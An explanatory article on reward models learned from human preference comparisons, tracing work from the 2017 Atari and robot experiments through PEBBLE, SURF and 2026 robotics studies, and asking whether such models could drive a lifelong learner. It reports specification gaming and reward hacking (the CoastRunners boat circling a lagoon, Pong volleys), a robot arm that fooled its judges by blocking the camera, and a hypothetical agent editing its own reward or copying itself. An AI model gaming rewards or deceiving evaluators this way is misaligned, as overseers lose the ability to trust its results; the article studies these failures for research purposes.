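# Reward models learned from human preference comparisons as the drive signal of a lifelong reinforcement learner

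## What a reward signal does, and the proposal to learn it from people

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent (a program, or a robot controlled by one) learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. The reward is a number the agent receives at each step, and for most of the field's history a programmer wrote the formula for it. Engineers can instead learn the reward from people. They show people pairs of short clips of the agent's behavior, ask which clip in each pair is better, and train a neural network, called the reward model, to predict the answers. The network's output then serves as the reward. So far, engineers have used these models for limited jobs, such as teaching a program one video game or adjusting a language model that can already write. It is much less clear whether a reward model could supply the main reward signal for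 an agent that learns throughout its life, as signals such as hunger and pain seem to do for an animal.

### Reward and value

Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook, uses the example of a recycling robot that collects empty cans. At each step the robot can search for cans, wait for someone to bring it one, or return to its charger, and its reward is the number of cans it collects. Its policy is its rule for choosing among these actions in each situation. In each pass through the learning loop, the robot observes its situation, acts, receives a reward, reaches a new situation, and adjusts its policy so that actions with good results become more likely.

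"Good results" cannot simply mean a high reward on the next step, as some invented numbers show. Suppose that searching on a full battery brings three cans and leaves the battery low. Searching on a low battery runs it flat, so that someone has to carry the robot to its charger, and the reward is −3. Waiting brings one can and leaves the battery as it was. Recharging brings nothing. Write V for the value of a situation, meaning the total reward that the robot can expect from there on, with each later step counting for 0.9 of the step before it. If the robot searches when the battery is full and recharges when it is low, then

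V(full) = 3 + 0.9 × V(low)

V(low) = 0 + 0.9 × V(full)

and so V(full) is about 15.8 and V(low) about 14.2. The same arithmetic scores each thing the robot might do next on a low battery, if it follows the sensible policy afterwards:

| Action on a low battery | Reward now | Battery afterwards | Value of the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | −3 | full | 11.2 |
| Wait | 1 | low | 13.8 |
| Recharge | 0 | full | 14.2 |

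Recharging earns less than waiting at the moment it happens, and it is still the best choice.

A real agent does not start out with these values and has to estimate them. Its estimate is the value function, and a common way to learn it is to correct the estimate a little after every step:

V(s) ← V(s) + α [ r + 0.9 × V(s′) − V(s) ]

Here s is the situation the agent has just left, s′ is the one it has reached, r is the reward it received on the way, and α is a small number that sets the speed of learning. The bracketed term is the error in the agent's prediction. The reward enters only through this error, after the agent has reached s′.

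Many agents also learn a world model, which predicts what will happen next if the agent takes a given action, and they can use it to plan. For example, when the robot considers searching on a low battery, its world model predicts a flat battery, its value function gives that outcome a low score, and the robot drops the plan without trying it. The reward signal plays no direct part in that decision because it scores only what has already happened.

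For most purposes, the distinction between a reward function and a value function is a technicality, since a value function that learns long enough from a reward signal comes to approximate it. But in *Reward Function Design*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes explains that the two can differ in situations unlike any the agent has met, and an agent that can invent new plans will produce such situations. Reward corrects the value function only after the agent has carried out a plan, which is too late if the plan was to copy itself elsewhere or edit its own reward function. His clearest example is people who refuse a highly addictive drug because they do not want to become addicted. Their brain's reward function would score the drug highly if they took it, but their value function gives the plan of taking it a low score, and the value function determines what they do. An alcoholic who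 takes disulfiram, a medicine that makes drinking unpleasant, goes further and changes the reward that drinking will bring. Such choices are prudent for the person, but an imagined designer of the reward function would see that the agent had overruled it.

The example assumes that the brain is a reinforcement learner in some useful sense. Byrnes grants, in a discussion under a companion post, *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, that this is controversial, and he suspects that much of the disagreement is over how broadly to define the term. The point about planning agents does not depend on this assumption. Even a perfectly accurate reward model would determine what such an agent learns from, but not what it pursues in a situation it has never experienced.

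### Why hand-written rewards go wrong

The reward function is a tiny part of an agent's code, but it strongly influences what the agent ends up doing. Byrnes illustrates this with AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself. With a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, it gets better and better at winning. If the two signs were swapped, it would become just as good at losing.

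Most goals are harder to write down than winning a board game. Even when success is easy to test, with a reward of 1 for finishing the task and 0 otherwise, an agent that acts at random may almost never finish and so have little to learn from. Booth, Knox and colleagues report that, in practice, experts use ad hoc trial and error to look for a denser reward, one the agent also receives along the way.

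OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes a well-known case of a reward signal failing to match its designers' aim. The company was training an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people would take the aim to be finishing the race quickly, ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points only for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect the aim well enough, and they included the game in an internal benchmark. Their agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and keep knocking over the same three targets, timing each pass to catch them as they reappeared. Although it repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

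This is specification gaming, in which an agent scores well on the reward as written through behavior its designers did not want. The learning worked, and a better algorithm would presumably have circled the lagoon more efficiently. DeepMind (2020) attributes the problem to reward shaping, the practice of rewarding an agent for intermediate steps. These extra rewards can change which policy is best unless they are "potential-based", meaning that each position has a fixed number and the reward for a move is the change in that number. Ignoring the discount on later steps, a boat that returns to its starting point under such a scheme earns no net shaping reward, whereas the lagoon's targets gave a reward on every lap.

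Clark and Amodei thought that a very small amount of human feedback might have kept the boat from going in circles. In the same post they warned that a neural network that infers the reward for a new game from the rewards of similar games could give high reward in "unnatural" regions that match no reasonable goal. A network fitted to human judgments could have the same problem.

### From writing the reward to learning it

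Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) argue in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* for learning the reward from people's choices. A robot learning to scramble an egg needs a reward that is a function of its sensor readings, but nobody knows how to write a function of camera images and joint angles that is high for well-scrambled eggs and low for everything else. If a person can do the task, the robot can learn from demonstrations. This doesn't work when the robot has many joints and a body very unlike a human's, because no person can show it how to move. But people can often recognize good behavior that they can't define or perform.

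A person could watch the agent and supply the reward directly, but deep reinforcement learning systems need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and the person would have to watch all of it. Christiano and colleagues judged this "prohibitively expensive". They instead had people judge a small sample of the behavior and trained a reward model to score the rest. They asked for comparisons rather than numerical scores because people found comparisons easier to give in some domains, and comparisons were equally useful for learning what people preferred. They tested the method on Atari games and simulated robots.

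Parts of the idea were older. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2019) traces one line of work back to TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), which Knox and Stone introduced in 2009. In TAMER, a person watches the agent act and responds to an action with approval, disapproval or nothing. A model learns to predict that response, and the agent takes the action with the highest predicted response. The agent does not add up future rewards, so any foresight has to come from the person. A second line of work used preferences between stretches of behavior. Wilson and colleagues (2012) inferred a target policy that they assumed the judge had in mind, but the choices in their experiments came from their own statistical model instead of people. Akrour and colleagues (2012, 2014) learned a reward from preferences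 over whole runs of behavior, in small problems where a weighted sum of hand-coded features could represent the reward. Christiano and colleagues estimate that by switching to clips of one or two seconds, they gathered about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's group, using less than ten times as much human time.

MacGlashan and colleagues (2017) built a method, COACH, on the premise that people's feedback depends on what the agent can already do. A trainer praises an improvement while it is new and stops once it has become routine. The same action would then earn different feedback at different stages of training, and a model that treats the feedback as a fixed reward would misread it. This problem is relevant to a lifelong learner, which never stops changing. Zhang and colleagues report that, in tests with simulated feedback, such algorithms' ability to converge depended critically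 on whether the feedback was of the kind they assumed. Comparisons may avoid part of the problem, since a judge who sees two clips side by side has less need of a private standard. But the judge's idea of what counts as better can also shift as the agent improves, so comparisons may not avoid all of it.

### An agent that never stops learning

The systems described so far learn a task, and then their training ends. A lifelong learner is an agent that keeps learning through one long life, with no separate training phase. Animals are lifelong learners, and a brain-like AGI would be one too, if anyone ever builds one. Byrnes uses AGI (artificial general intelligence) to mean AI that can do such things as invent technologies and carry out complex projects. A brain-like AGI would do them by methods similar to the brain's. He expects it to use some not-yet-invented variation on actor-critic model-based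 reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns a policy (the actor), a value function (the critic) and a world model.

In this picture, the reward function is the one part that the agent does not learn. In people it consists of innate drives (pain is bad, eating when hungry is good), which Byrnes locates in a small, largely hardwired part of the brain he calls the steering subsystem. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, he argues that all human desires, including those for compassion and justice, come directly or indirectly from these drives. He draws on AI to argue that model-based reinforcement learning does not produce motives by itself. If the reward function of MuZero, a game-playing program that learns its own world model, always returned zero, the program would make random moves forever. The ability to predict outcomes gives an agent no reason to prefer one to another.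 The programmers of a brain-like AGI would also have a slot in their code for a reward function, and Byrnes regards what belongs there as an open problem. A reward model fitted to human comparisons is one candidate.

The reward signal would have to be on from the start, when the agent can do almost nothing and a judge has no competent behavior to prefer. Learning would never finish, so engineers would have no final policy to test, freeze and release. The signal would also be the source of everything the agent comes to want. In this last respect the agent would differ sharply from language models, whose abilities, Byrnes argues in *The technical alignment problem* (revised January 2026), come overwhelmingly from imitating human text. A language model's reward model adjusts a system that has already absorbed a great deal of human behavior. A brain-like AGI would not have learned that behavior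 beforehand, so an error in the reward model would affect its motives from the beginning.

As such an agent keeps learning, it would reach situations that no judge has seen, and the reward model would have to score behavior unlike anything it was fitted to. Training the reward model on new comparisons can correct it, but each correction changes the reward and leaves the value function with estimates learned under the old one. Christiano and colleagues faced a mild form of this nonstationarity within single training runs, and chose learning algorithms they expected to tolerate a changing reward.

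The agent would also optimize for a very long time. A learned reward, too, can give high scores to bad behavior, and an agent that trains for years has more chances to find such behavior than one that trains for a weekend. Past some point, the reward model's score may keep rising while the true reward, which is what the designers care about, falls. Researchers call this overoptimization.

A lifelong learner never stops producing behavior, and people have time to review only a small fraction of it. This limit makes the other two difficulties worse, because new comparisons are the obvious remedy both when an agent has outgrown its reward model and when it has learned to exploit that model.

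Nobody has tested the proposal directly. No brain-like AGI exists, and no one has trained even a simple agent through a long, open-ended life on a reward learned from comparisons alone. The evidence is therefore indirect, and much of it comes from agents that learned one task for a fixed number of steps, as in the 2017 experiments on Atari games and simulated robots.

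## Atari and simulated-robot experiments with human judges

The agents in the 2017 experiments started as random networks and the reward model was their only source of reward, so they resemble the imagined lifelong learner more than a language model does. Christiano and colleagues tried to keep other information about the goal from reaching the agents. Simulators commonly end a run when a robot falls over or a game character dies, and these endings can teach an agent something about its task. The researchers therefore let the robots continue after a fall and joined each game's lives and restarts into one continuous run. They also blacked out the score on the Atari screen, because a network could have learned to read the reward from it.

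### How the reward model learns from comparisons

Three processes run at the same time, without waiting for one another. In the first, the agent plays its game or moves its robot while a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the sum of predicted rewards. The second picks pairs of clips from the agent's behavior and sends them to a judge. The third fits the reward model to the judge's answers.

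Because the reward shifts during a run, the researchers used policy gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly toward actions that have recently done better than expected. They used A2C for the Atari games and TRPO for the robots. TRPO limits how far the policy can move in one update and relies on this limit to keep the agent exploring. The agent may explore too little when the reward keeps changing, so the researchers adjusted TRPO's entropy bonus, a small extra reward for varied actions. They took the other settings for both algorithms from earlier work on ordinary rewards.

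The judge sees two clips and can choose either one, call a tie, or answer "can't tell". The system throws away the "can't tell" answers. To learn from the rest, it treats the reward model as a predictor of the judge's choices. Write R(A) for the sum of the predicted rewards over all the steps of clip A. Then the predicted probability that the judge prefers A to B is

P(A over B) = exp R(A) / [ exp R(A) + exp R(B) ]

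This is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians have used since 1952 to turn pairwise choices into scores. Chess ratings work similarly, since the gap between two players' ratings gives an estimate of the chance that one beats the other. The model depends only on differences between scores, so comparisons don't determine the reward's zero point, and the system shifts and rescales the predicted rewards before the agent learns from them.

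Here is a small example of the calculation, with invented numbers and clips of three steps each. The clips in the simulated-robot experiments had between 15 and 60 steps.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted reward, clip A | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Predicted reward, clip B | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

The formula gives P(A over B) = 4.48 / (4.48 + 1.65) = 0.73. To allow for carelessness, Christiano and colleagues assumed that a judge answers at random 10 percent of the time. A random answer favors A half the time, so the probability becomes 0.9 × 0.73 + 0.05, or 0.71.

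The system compares this prediction with the judge's actual choice using the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that choice. The loss is 0.35 if the judge picked A and 1.23 if the judge picked B. A tie counts as half of each, or 0.79. Training adjusts the network to minimize the total loss over the stored comparisons. After a vote for B, it lowers the predicted rewards of the steps in A and raises those of the steps in B. The loss pushes the predicted reward of every step in a clip equally, because the judge's answer applies to the whole clip. The network can learn which steps deserved the credit only by fitting many comparisons at once.

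The 10 percent allowance makes the most difference when the two clips' sums are far apart. Suppose clip A's sum is 10 points higher than clip B's and the judge presses the wrong key. Under the plain formula the loss is about 10, and training would distort the network to fit that one mistake. With the allowance, the loss can't exceed about 3.

The reward model is an ensemble of three networks, each trained on its own random resample of the comparisons. The system normalizes their outputs and averages them. To choose which pairs to show the judge, the system draws ten times as many candidates as it needs, has each network predict the judge's answer, and picks the pairs on which the predictions vary most. For example, it would pick a pair with predictions of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 before a pair with 0.7, 0.7 and 0.8. Christiano and colleagues called this method "a crude approximation" and would have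 preferred to estimate how useful each answer would be.

### Results on tasks with a known score

The judges were contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm. For the Atari games, they first played the game for five minutes. They were told to choose the clip "in which better things happen", to consider only events they could see in the clip, and to ignore how the agent had got into its situation. A guide to each task explained what "better" meant. In Pong, for example, it was good to knock the ball past the opponent's paddle and bad to let it past one's own. Because the judges rated only visible events, the agent's value function had to learn which situations lead to them. The judges were also conveying a goal that the researchers had already put into words, which is easier than conveying values nobody has written down.

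For comparison, the researchers also trained some agents with a synthetic judge, a program that always picks the clip with the higher true reward, and others with ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward.

The eight robot tasks, run in a physics simulator, included balancing a pendulum, reaching for a target, and making one-legged, two-legged and four-legged bodies move to the right. With 700 human comparisons per task, the agents performed nearly as well as ordinary reinforcement learning on all eight, although training was less stable. Human answers ranged from about half as useful as the synthetic judge's to equally useful, except on the four-legged "Ant", where they were more useful. This was apparently because the instructions asked people to prefer a robot that was standing upright, which turned out to be a helpful intermediate reward.

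With 1,400 synthetic comparisons, the agents did slightly better than those trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suspect that the reward model had learned to reward behavior that usually comes just before a high score. If so, it was partly acting as a value function. This speeds up learning on a short task, but the boat that circled a lagoon for points was also collecting intermediate rewards, so such a reward model could do harm when an agent has longer to exploit it.

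The seven Atari games were harder. The researchers collected 5,500 human comparisons per game, and contractors took three to five seconds to answer on average. On BeamRider and Pong, agents trained on 3,300 answers from the synthetic judge matched or approached ordinary reinforcement learning. On Seaquest and Qbert, agents trained by the synthetic judge reached a similar level more slowly, and on Space Invaders and Breakout they improved substantially but did not catch up. Agents trained by human judges usually did as well as those trained by the synthetic judge or slightly worse, and often about as well as agents trained on 40 percent fewer synthetic answers. Christiano and colleagues attributed the shortfall to possible mistakes, disagreements between contractors, and uneven working pace, which could concentrate the comparisons in narrow parts of the agent's experience.

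The agent trained by people never got past the first level of Qbert, a game in which the player hops around a pyramid to change the color of its blocks. The researchers thought that short clips of the game might be confusing to judge. In *Learning through human feedback*, DeepMind's announcement of the work, Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) wrote that the system failed to work at all on "a couple of games like Qbert and Breakout". This seems inconsistent with the published Breakout results, at least for the synthetic judge, whose agents scored 20, or 50 with enough comparisons.

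On Enduro, a driving game in which the player has to overtake other cars, an agent trained on human preferences did better than one trained on the true reward. An agent that steers at random rarely passes another car, so it seldom earns any reward. The human judges tended to prefer any progress toward passing, which gave the agent a signal it could follow. The preference-trained agent outscored the ordinary A3C agent (A2C is a variant of A3C) and roughly matched DQN, an older method.

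The judges saw very little of what the agents did in these tasks. For an Atari game, the 5,500 pairs of clips covered at most 275,000 of the agent's 50 million steps, or about 0.5%.

### Behavior that no score describes

The researchers also tried three tasks that have no true reward, and judged the behavior themselves. After 900 comparisons, made in under an hour, the one-legged Hopper robot learned to do a backflip, land upright and repeat. A two-legged runner learned to move forward on one leg after 800 comparisons. An Enduro agent learned to stay level with other cars after about 1,300 comparisons, although changes in the background disrupted this behavior.

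OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) adds that the backflipping robot had about 70 hours of simulated experience. OpenAI's researchers also spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand. It worked, but they found the result much less elegant than the backflip learned from comparisons. This was their own opinion of two animations, and nobody scored either robot independently. Still, it is fair evidence that someone who can recognize a backflip can teach it faster than a programmer can write a reward for it.

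The same post describes a robot that fooled its judges. It was supposed to grasp an object, but it placed its hand between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to be holding it. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to help judges see depth, but someone had to notice the trick first. A reward model learns what looks good from the judge's viewpoint, and in this case the camera angle made that differ from what the designers wanted.

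### Which parts of the method mattered

Christiano and colleagues also removed or changed parts of their system one at a time to see what each contributed. They used the synthetic judge, so human error could not cause any failures. They tried choosing pairs at random, using a single network instead of three, dropping one of the methods that prevent overfitting, comparing single frames instead of clips on the robot tasks, and fitting the reward model to numerical scores. In a sixth test, they collected all the comparisons at the start of training.

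The last test, in which the reward model had seen only a beginner's play, matters most for a lifelong learner. On Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of shots. A beginner at Pong constantly misses the ball and presumably almost never wins a point, so its clips show clearly that missing is bad but show little about scoring. Once the agent could return every ball, it was doing everything the reward model had learned to reward. Leike and colleagues describe the same failure as reward hacking. On their account, the agent keeps exploring after the feedback stops, and the reward model has to estimate rewards for situations nobody has judged. Some estimates are too high, and the agent learns to seek those situations out.

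The reward model went wrong here even though the judge was perfect and the game was simple, because the agent's behavior had changed and the comparisons did not cover the new behavior. When the comparisons continued during training, however, Pong was one of the games on which the method worked best. Christiano and colleagues concluded that human feedback generally has to be given throughout the agent's learning rather than all beforehand.

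Clip length also made a large difference. With single frames instead of clips, the system would have needed many more comparisons to reach the same results on the robot tasks. Longer clips taught the reward model more per clip but less per frame. Judges needed a while to understand even a very short clip, but beyond a certain length, the time they took grew roughly in proportion to the clip. The researchers aimed for the shortest clip at which this began. One to two seconds therefore made the best use of judges' time on these tasks, whose goals all show up within a second or two. The experiments give little evidence about the best clip length for goals that take an hour to show any result.

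Comparisons worked much better than numerical scores on the robot tasks, where the size of the rewards varies widely. On Atari, the researchers had clipped the rewards to little more than their sign, and neither method won consistently. Selecting the pairs on which the reward models disagreed most gave mixed results, and on some tasks it was worse than selecting pairs at random.

### Asking less often as training goes on

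If the comparisons have to continue, somebody has to decide how often to ask. The researchers collected 500 Atari comparisons from the untrained agent and fitted the reward model to them before any reinforcement learning began. They did this to reduce the risk of "irreversibly learning a bad policy" from a reward model that knew nothing yet. After that, the rate of new comparisons followed

rate at step T ∝ 5,000,000 / (T + 5,000,000)

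The comparison rate falls to half its initial value after 5 million steps and to a tenth after 45 million. Over a run of 50 million steps, the agent would receive half of its remaining comparisons in roughly the first 12 million. The robot tasks decreased the rate in the same way over a shorter timescale, with a quarter of the comparisons coming from the untrained agent. This schedule was meant to produce a good reward model early and still let it adapt as the agent reached new situations.

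Such a schedule never reaches zero, and in a long run each doubling of the training time adds about the same number of comparisons. That seems manageable for an agent that learns for years, but the schedule suits an agent whose behavior settles down. An agent learning Pong sees fewer new situations as it masters the game, while one that keeps moving on to new work might see as many in its tenth year as in its first. By then the schedule would have cut its supervision to almost nothing.

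Two other settings rest on the same expectation. The Atari system kept only the latest 3,000 comparisons so that new ones would carry enough weight, and by the end of a 5,500-comparison run it had dropped the earliest. This does little harm in a game, but a lifelong learner might lose its judges' early judgments of behavior it could still return to. The researchers also lowered the agent's learning rate linearly, on a schedule that would reach zero at 80 million steps, although the runs stopped at 50 million. A lifelong learner could not follow that schedule to its end, because it would stop learning.

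### What the experiments leave untested

Each agent learned one task from a reward model trained for that task alone, so the experiments can't show whether a single reward model could cover the many things a lifelong learner would do, or whether teaching it a new goal would damage the old ones. The runs were also short. Fifty million Atari steps, at 15 steps per second, are about 39 days of play, which a computer completed in about a day. Co-author Dario Amodei told The Register (*OpenAI, DeepMind double team to make future AI machines safer*, 2017) that the results at that point were limited to very simple environments.

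Every human result in the main experiments comes from a single run, while the curves for the synthetic judge average five runs on the robot tasks and three on Atari. On two robot tasks, the human judge was one of the authors. *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper*, a blog post by a programmer who rebuilt the system over eight months, shows why one run is weak evidence. On his simplest test, moving a dot to the middle of a square, the settings he thought were working succeeded in one run out of three. The original implementation may well have been more reliable than his. His project page, *Reproduction of OpenAI and DeepMind's Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, lists Pong with synthetic comparisons and the keep-level version of Enduro with human comparisons among his successes.

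His training runs failed for a couple of months because of an error in how he scaled the rewards and the images. Later, he corrected a mistake in the reward model, and the correction completely broke the training. In both cases, the reward model predicted comparisons as accurately as it should have. Good accuracy on comparisons does not guarantee that an agent can learn from the reward, so someone running a lifelong learner would want a better warning sign than comparison accuracy.

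The tasks had known scores, so the researchers could measure how far each reward model fell short. They could also see for themselves that endless volleys are a poor way to play Pong. Relying on known scores limits what the experiments show about a lifelong learner, which would have no true score. The same judges whose comparisons produced its reward would have to be able to see its mistakes.

### From game agents to language models

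Much of the later work on human comparisons has used language models. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the same method to a version of GPT-2, an OpenAI language model already trained on a large body of web text. People picked the best of four continuations or summaries instead of the better of two clips, and the loss was the same formula extended to four options. The reward model also started as a copy of the language model, because scoring text requires understanding it.

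The main addition was a penalty for drifting away from the original model. The policy's reward became

reward = reward model's score − β × ln(new probability of the text / original probability)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. If training had made some text ten times as likely as it was in the original model, the penalty for producing it would be 2.3 × β. One of its purposes was to keep the policy within the range where the reward model was still valid. An agent that starts from nothing has no such anchor, because its original policy is random and staying close to it would mean learning nothing. The penalty that makes the recipe safer for language models is therefore unavailable, at least in this form, for the kind of agent considered here.

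The Pong result held only partly for language models. When Ziegler and colleagues kept collecting comparisons while the model trained, judges preferred its summaries of Reddit posts 71 percent of the time to those of a model trained only on comparisons collected beforehand. Continued collection made no difference for simpler changes of style, which needed only about 5,000 comparisons. They also collected most of the comparisons early, with three-quarters of those planned for the training run arriving by the halfway point, and the rate of collection fell to zero when training ended.

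People disagreed much more than the 10 percent allowance might suggest, though the four-way choice makes the figures hard to compare. The researchers agreed with one another on about 60 percent of questions, compared with the 25 percent expected from guessing. They agreed with their hired judges on 38 percent of the sentiment questions and 46 percent of the questions about Reddit summaries. The summarizing models mostly copied whole sentences from the source. Judges liked this, possibly because it let them quickly check that a summary was accurate.

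*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) then used a larger set of comparisons to train models whose summaries people preferred to the human-written reference summaries. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues extended the approach to a wide range of users' requests in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*.

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists other differences from standard reinforcement learning besides starting from a trained model. The reward model usually gives one score to a whole response, and the response typically has no effect on which prompt comes next. A language model trained this way doesn't need to plan for the situations its own actions will create. We can therefore learn a good deal about human judges and reward models from language models, but less about an agent whose actions affect what it faces later. When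 language models now learn longer tasks, the reward often comes from something other than a preference model. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), training for reasoning and multi-step work uses a verifier instead, such as a program that checks whether a mathematical answer is correct.

### Use for robots and other agents in 2026

Robotics research still uses the 2017 formula. *PrefO2O* (2026), a method for robot control, sums predicted rewards over a clip and fits them with the same cross-entropy loss. *RENEW* (2026) applies the formula to people's comparisons to improve the agent's world model, and the goal comes from another source. How best to choose which pairs to ask about also remains an open question. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) tests selection by disagreement on 12 tasks, and on two of them its own method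 does far worse than when it picks pairs at random. Like the 2017 ablations, its main experiments use only a synthetic judge instead of real people.

Researchers now often use the learned reward as a supplement. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a robot's policy learns from an ordinary task reward plus a human reward for qualities such as safety and smoothness, and people give reasons along with their choices. *OHP-RL* (2026) takes its preferences from the moments when a person steps in to correct the robot, rather than from clip comparisons. Both designs are sensible for a machine with a defined job, but the task reward still supplies much of the motivation, so neither tests whether comparisons could supply all of it.

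*Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) may be the closest recent relative of the 2017 experiments. The researchers' robot arm folds shorts, lays a table and moves toast to a plate with a spatula. They found that the older question of which behavior is better overall becomes ambiguous on long tasks. One attempt may move the toast unhygienically with the gripper fingers, while another uses the spatula but drops the toast. Two short clips may also show different stages of the task. The researchers therefore showed people pairs of whole attempts and asked them to compare each pair separately on every quality they thought relevant, such as speed or carefulness. On the toast task, people made 1,477 of these comparisons across 295 pairs.

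Across four real tasks, with 20 trials for each method, the new method's success rate was on average 38 percentage points higher than that of the next best method. Its advantage was less clear in simulation. On a task of sorting objects into containers, single overall preferences did nearly as well (79 percent success against 84, with overlapping margins of error), while a method trained on success signals reached 17 percent. So the 2017 question, which asks for one overall preference, still gives useful information about a longer task, even though it combines several qualities into one judgment. Torne and colleagues also found that their judges' standards rose during training. Early on, people judged whether the robot had folded the shorts at all, and once it did so reliably they began to complain about wrinkles. The designers of COACH expected human trainers to change their standards in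 this way, and here the change appeared in comparisons.

Unlike the agents of 2017, these robots had recorded demonstrations to learn from before anyone compared clips. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Robometer*, go further and train one general reward model on more than a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot. The model learns partly from comparisons, but a program generates these by rule, so nobody has to compare clips. The rules rank a successful attempt above a failed one, the right task above the wrong one, and a video played forward above the same video rewound partway. The training data deliberately includes failures because a robot that is still learning will fail often, and the reward model has to score those attempts sensibly. In tests on real robots, policies trained with the model's help succeeded 2.4 to 4.5 times as often as those using the best alternative. The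 model rewards progress on a task that someone has already named.

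## Experiments that cut the number of comparisons

In 2017, a simple robot task took 700 human comparisons and an Atari game took 5,500. Harder tasks, such as making a simulated robot arm open a drawer, needed far more, sometimes tens of thousands per task. Researchers have since found several ways to reduce these numbers. Most of these researchers counted answers from a synthetic judge, a program with access to the true reward, so their figures don't carry over directly to people.

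### Exploring first and reusing experience

Christiano and colleagues chose "on-policy" learning algorithms, which could tolerate a changing reward. These algorithms learn only from what the current policy has just done and then discard it, so the agent needs a lot of fresh experience and the judge has to supervise more of it. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) instead used soft actor-critic (SAC), an "off-policy" algorithm that stores the agent's experience and learns from the same steps many times.

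Training starts before anyone gives feedback. An untrained agent moves at random, so its clips look much alike and a judge can say little about them. For the first 10,000 steps, PEBBLE therefore gives the agent a reward for novelty:

r = ln ( distance from s to s_k )

Here, s is the robot's current situation, such as its joint angles and speeds, and s_k is the k-th most similar situation in its stored experience. The reward is high when the robot does something unlike anything it has done before. By the time the judge starts comparing clips, the robot moves in varied ways, so its clips are worth comparing.

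A programmer wrote the novelty reward, and it resembles innate curiosity more than a learned preference. This is harmless in a simulator, but a capable agent in the real world would start by seeking out whatever it had not yet done, before anyone had taught it what to avoid.

After this phase, the system alternated between feedback and learning. On the walking and running tasks, it held a feedback session of up to 140 comparisons every 20,000 steps, then refitted the reward model and resumed training the policy with SAC.

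When an algorithm reuses old experience, each new reward model makes the stored rewards out of date. Suppose an early reward model gives 0.6 to a stored step in which a two-legged robot drags one leg. The judge then prefers clips in which the robot uses both legs, and the refitted model gives the same step 0.1. The stored reward is still 0.6, and SAC uses it to update its value function whenever it samples that step. If half the stored examples of dragging have the old reward and half have the new one, the agent learns from an average reward of about 0.35.

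Whenever the reward model changes, PEBBLE relabels all its stored experience with the new model's rewards. Lee and colleagues tested the contributions of relabeling and early exploration on a task in which a four-legged robot learns to walk from 1,400 comparisons. Relabeling alone improved performance significantly, and early exploration improved it further.

Relabeling does more to counter nonstationarity than the other techniques in this line of work, but it has limits for a lifelong learner. It corrects the stored rewards at once, while the value function keeps its old estimates until further training overwrites them. It also requires the raw experience, so a lifelong learner would have to store and rescore everything it had ever done, or accept that some of its value estimates came from experience it can no longer rescore.

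On three walking and running tasks, PEBBLE used 1,400 comparisons from a synthetic judge and matched SAC trained on the true reward. In the same paper, the 2017 method was rebuilt with a newer on-policy algorithm, but it could not match that algorithm trained on the true reward, even with as many as 2,100 comparisons. PEBBLE also matched training on the true reward on six robot-arm tasks from Meta-World, a standard set of simulated manipulation tasks, using 2,500 to 50,000 comparisons per task.

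Lee, Smith and Abbeel also acted as judges, and needed far fewer comparisons. They taught a one-legged robot to do a backflip with 50 comparisons, where the 2017 researchers had used 900, and a four-legged robot to wave a front leg with 200. No task took more than an hour of human time. The backflip and the wave have no true reward, so the only evidence of success is that the robots looked right to the people who trained them. In another case, a hand-written reward gave its maximum score to a two-legged robot that walked on one leg. After 200 human comparisons, the robot walked on both.

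### More training from each answer

An agent keeps producing clips that nobody has judged. Park, Seo and colleagues (2022), in *SURF*, used these for training through pseudo-labeling, a technique from image recognition. The reward model predicts which of two unjudged clips a judge would prefer. If its confidence is above 99 percent (99.9 percent on some tasks), the system trains on the prediction as though it were a judge's answer. They drew ten unjudged pairs for each judged one.

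They also made several training examples out of each real answer. Their program trims both clips in a judged pair to the same shorter length, starting at random points, and keeps the judge's answer. This assumes that a small trim usually won't change which clip a person prefers. The assumption fails if the trim removes the event that decided the answer.

On a window-opening task, SURF matched training on the true reward using 400 comparisons, whereas PEBBLE had needed 2,500. On a walking task, SURF's two techniques each helped separately and worked best together. Park and colleagues write that a person could answer the 100 or 1,000 comparisons they budgeted for walking and running in only a few minutes. That is plausible for 100, but 1,000 would take about an hour at the three to five seconds per answer that contractors took on Atari clips.

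Pseudo-labels contain no new information about what people want. They make the reward model more certain of what it already predicts, which helps if the predictions are right but would presumably strengthen any confident mistakes. Consistent with this, performance on the walking task dropped when the researchers lowered the confidence threshold to 95 percent. A lifelong learner would regularly meet situations far from anything its judges had seen, where a network's confidence is least reliable.

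### Starting from other tasks

Hejna and Sadigh (2022), in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, trained a reward model on comparisons from ten earlier robot-arm tasks and then adapted it to six new ones. The aim was to need fewer comparisons for each new task, just as a person who has learned to open windows and drawers needs little instruction to open a door.

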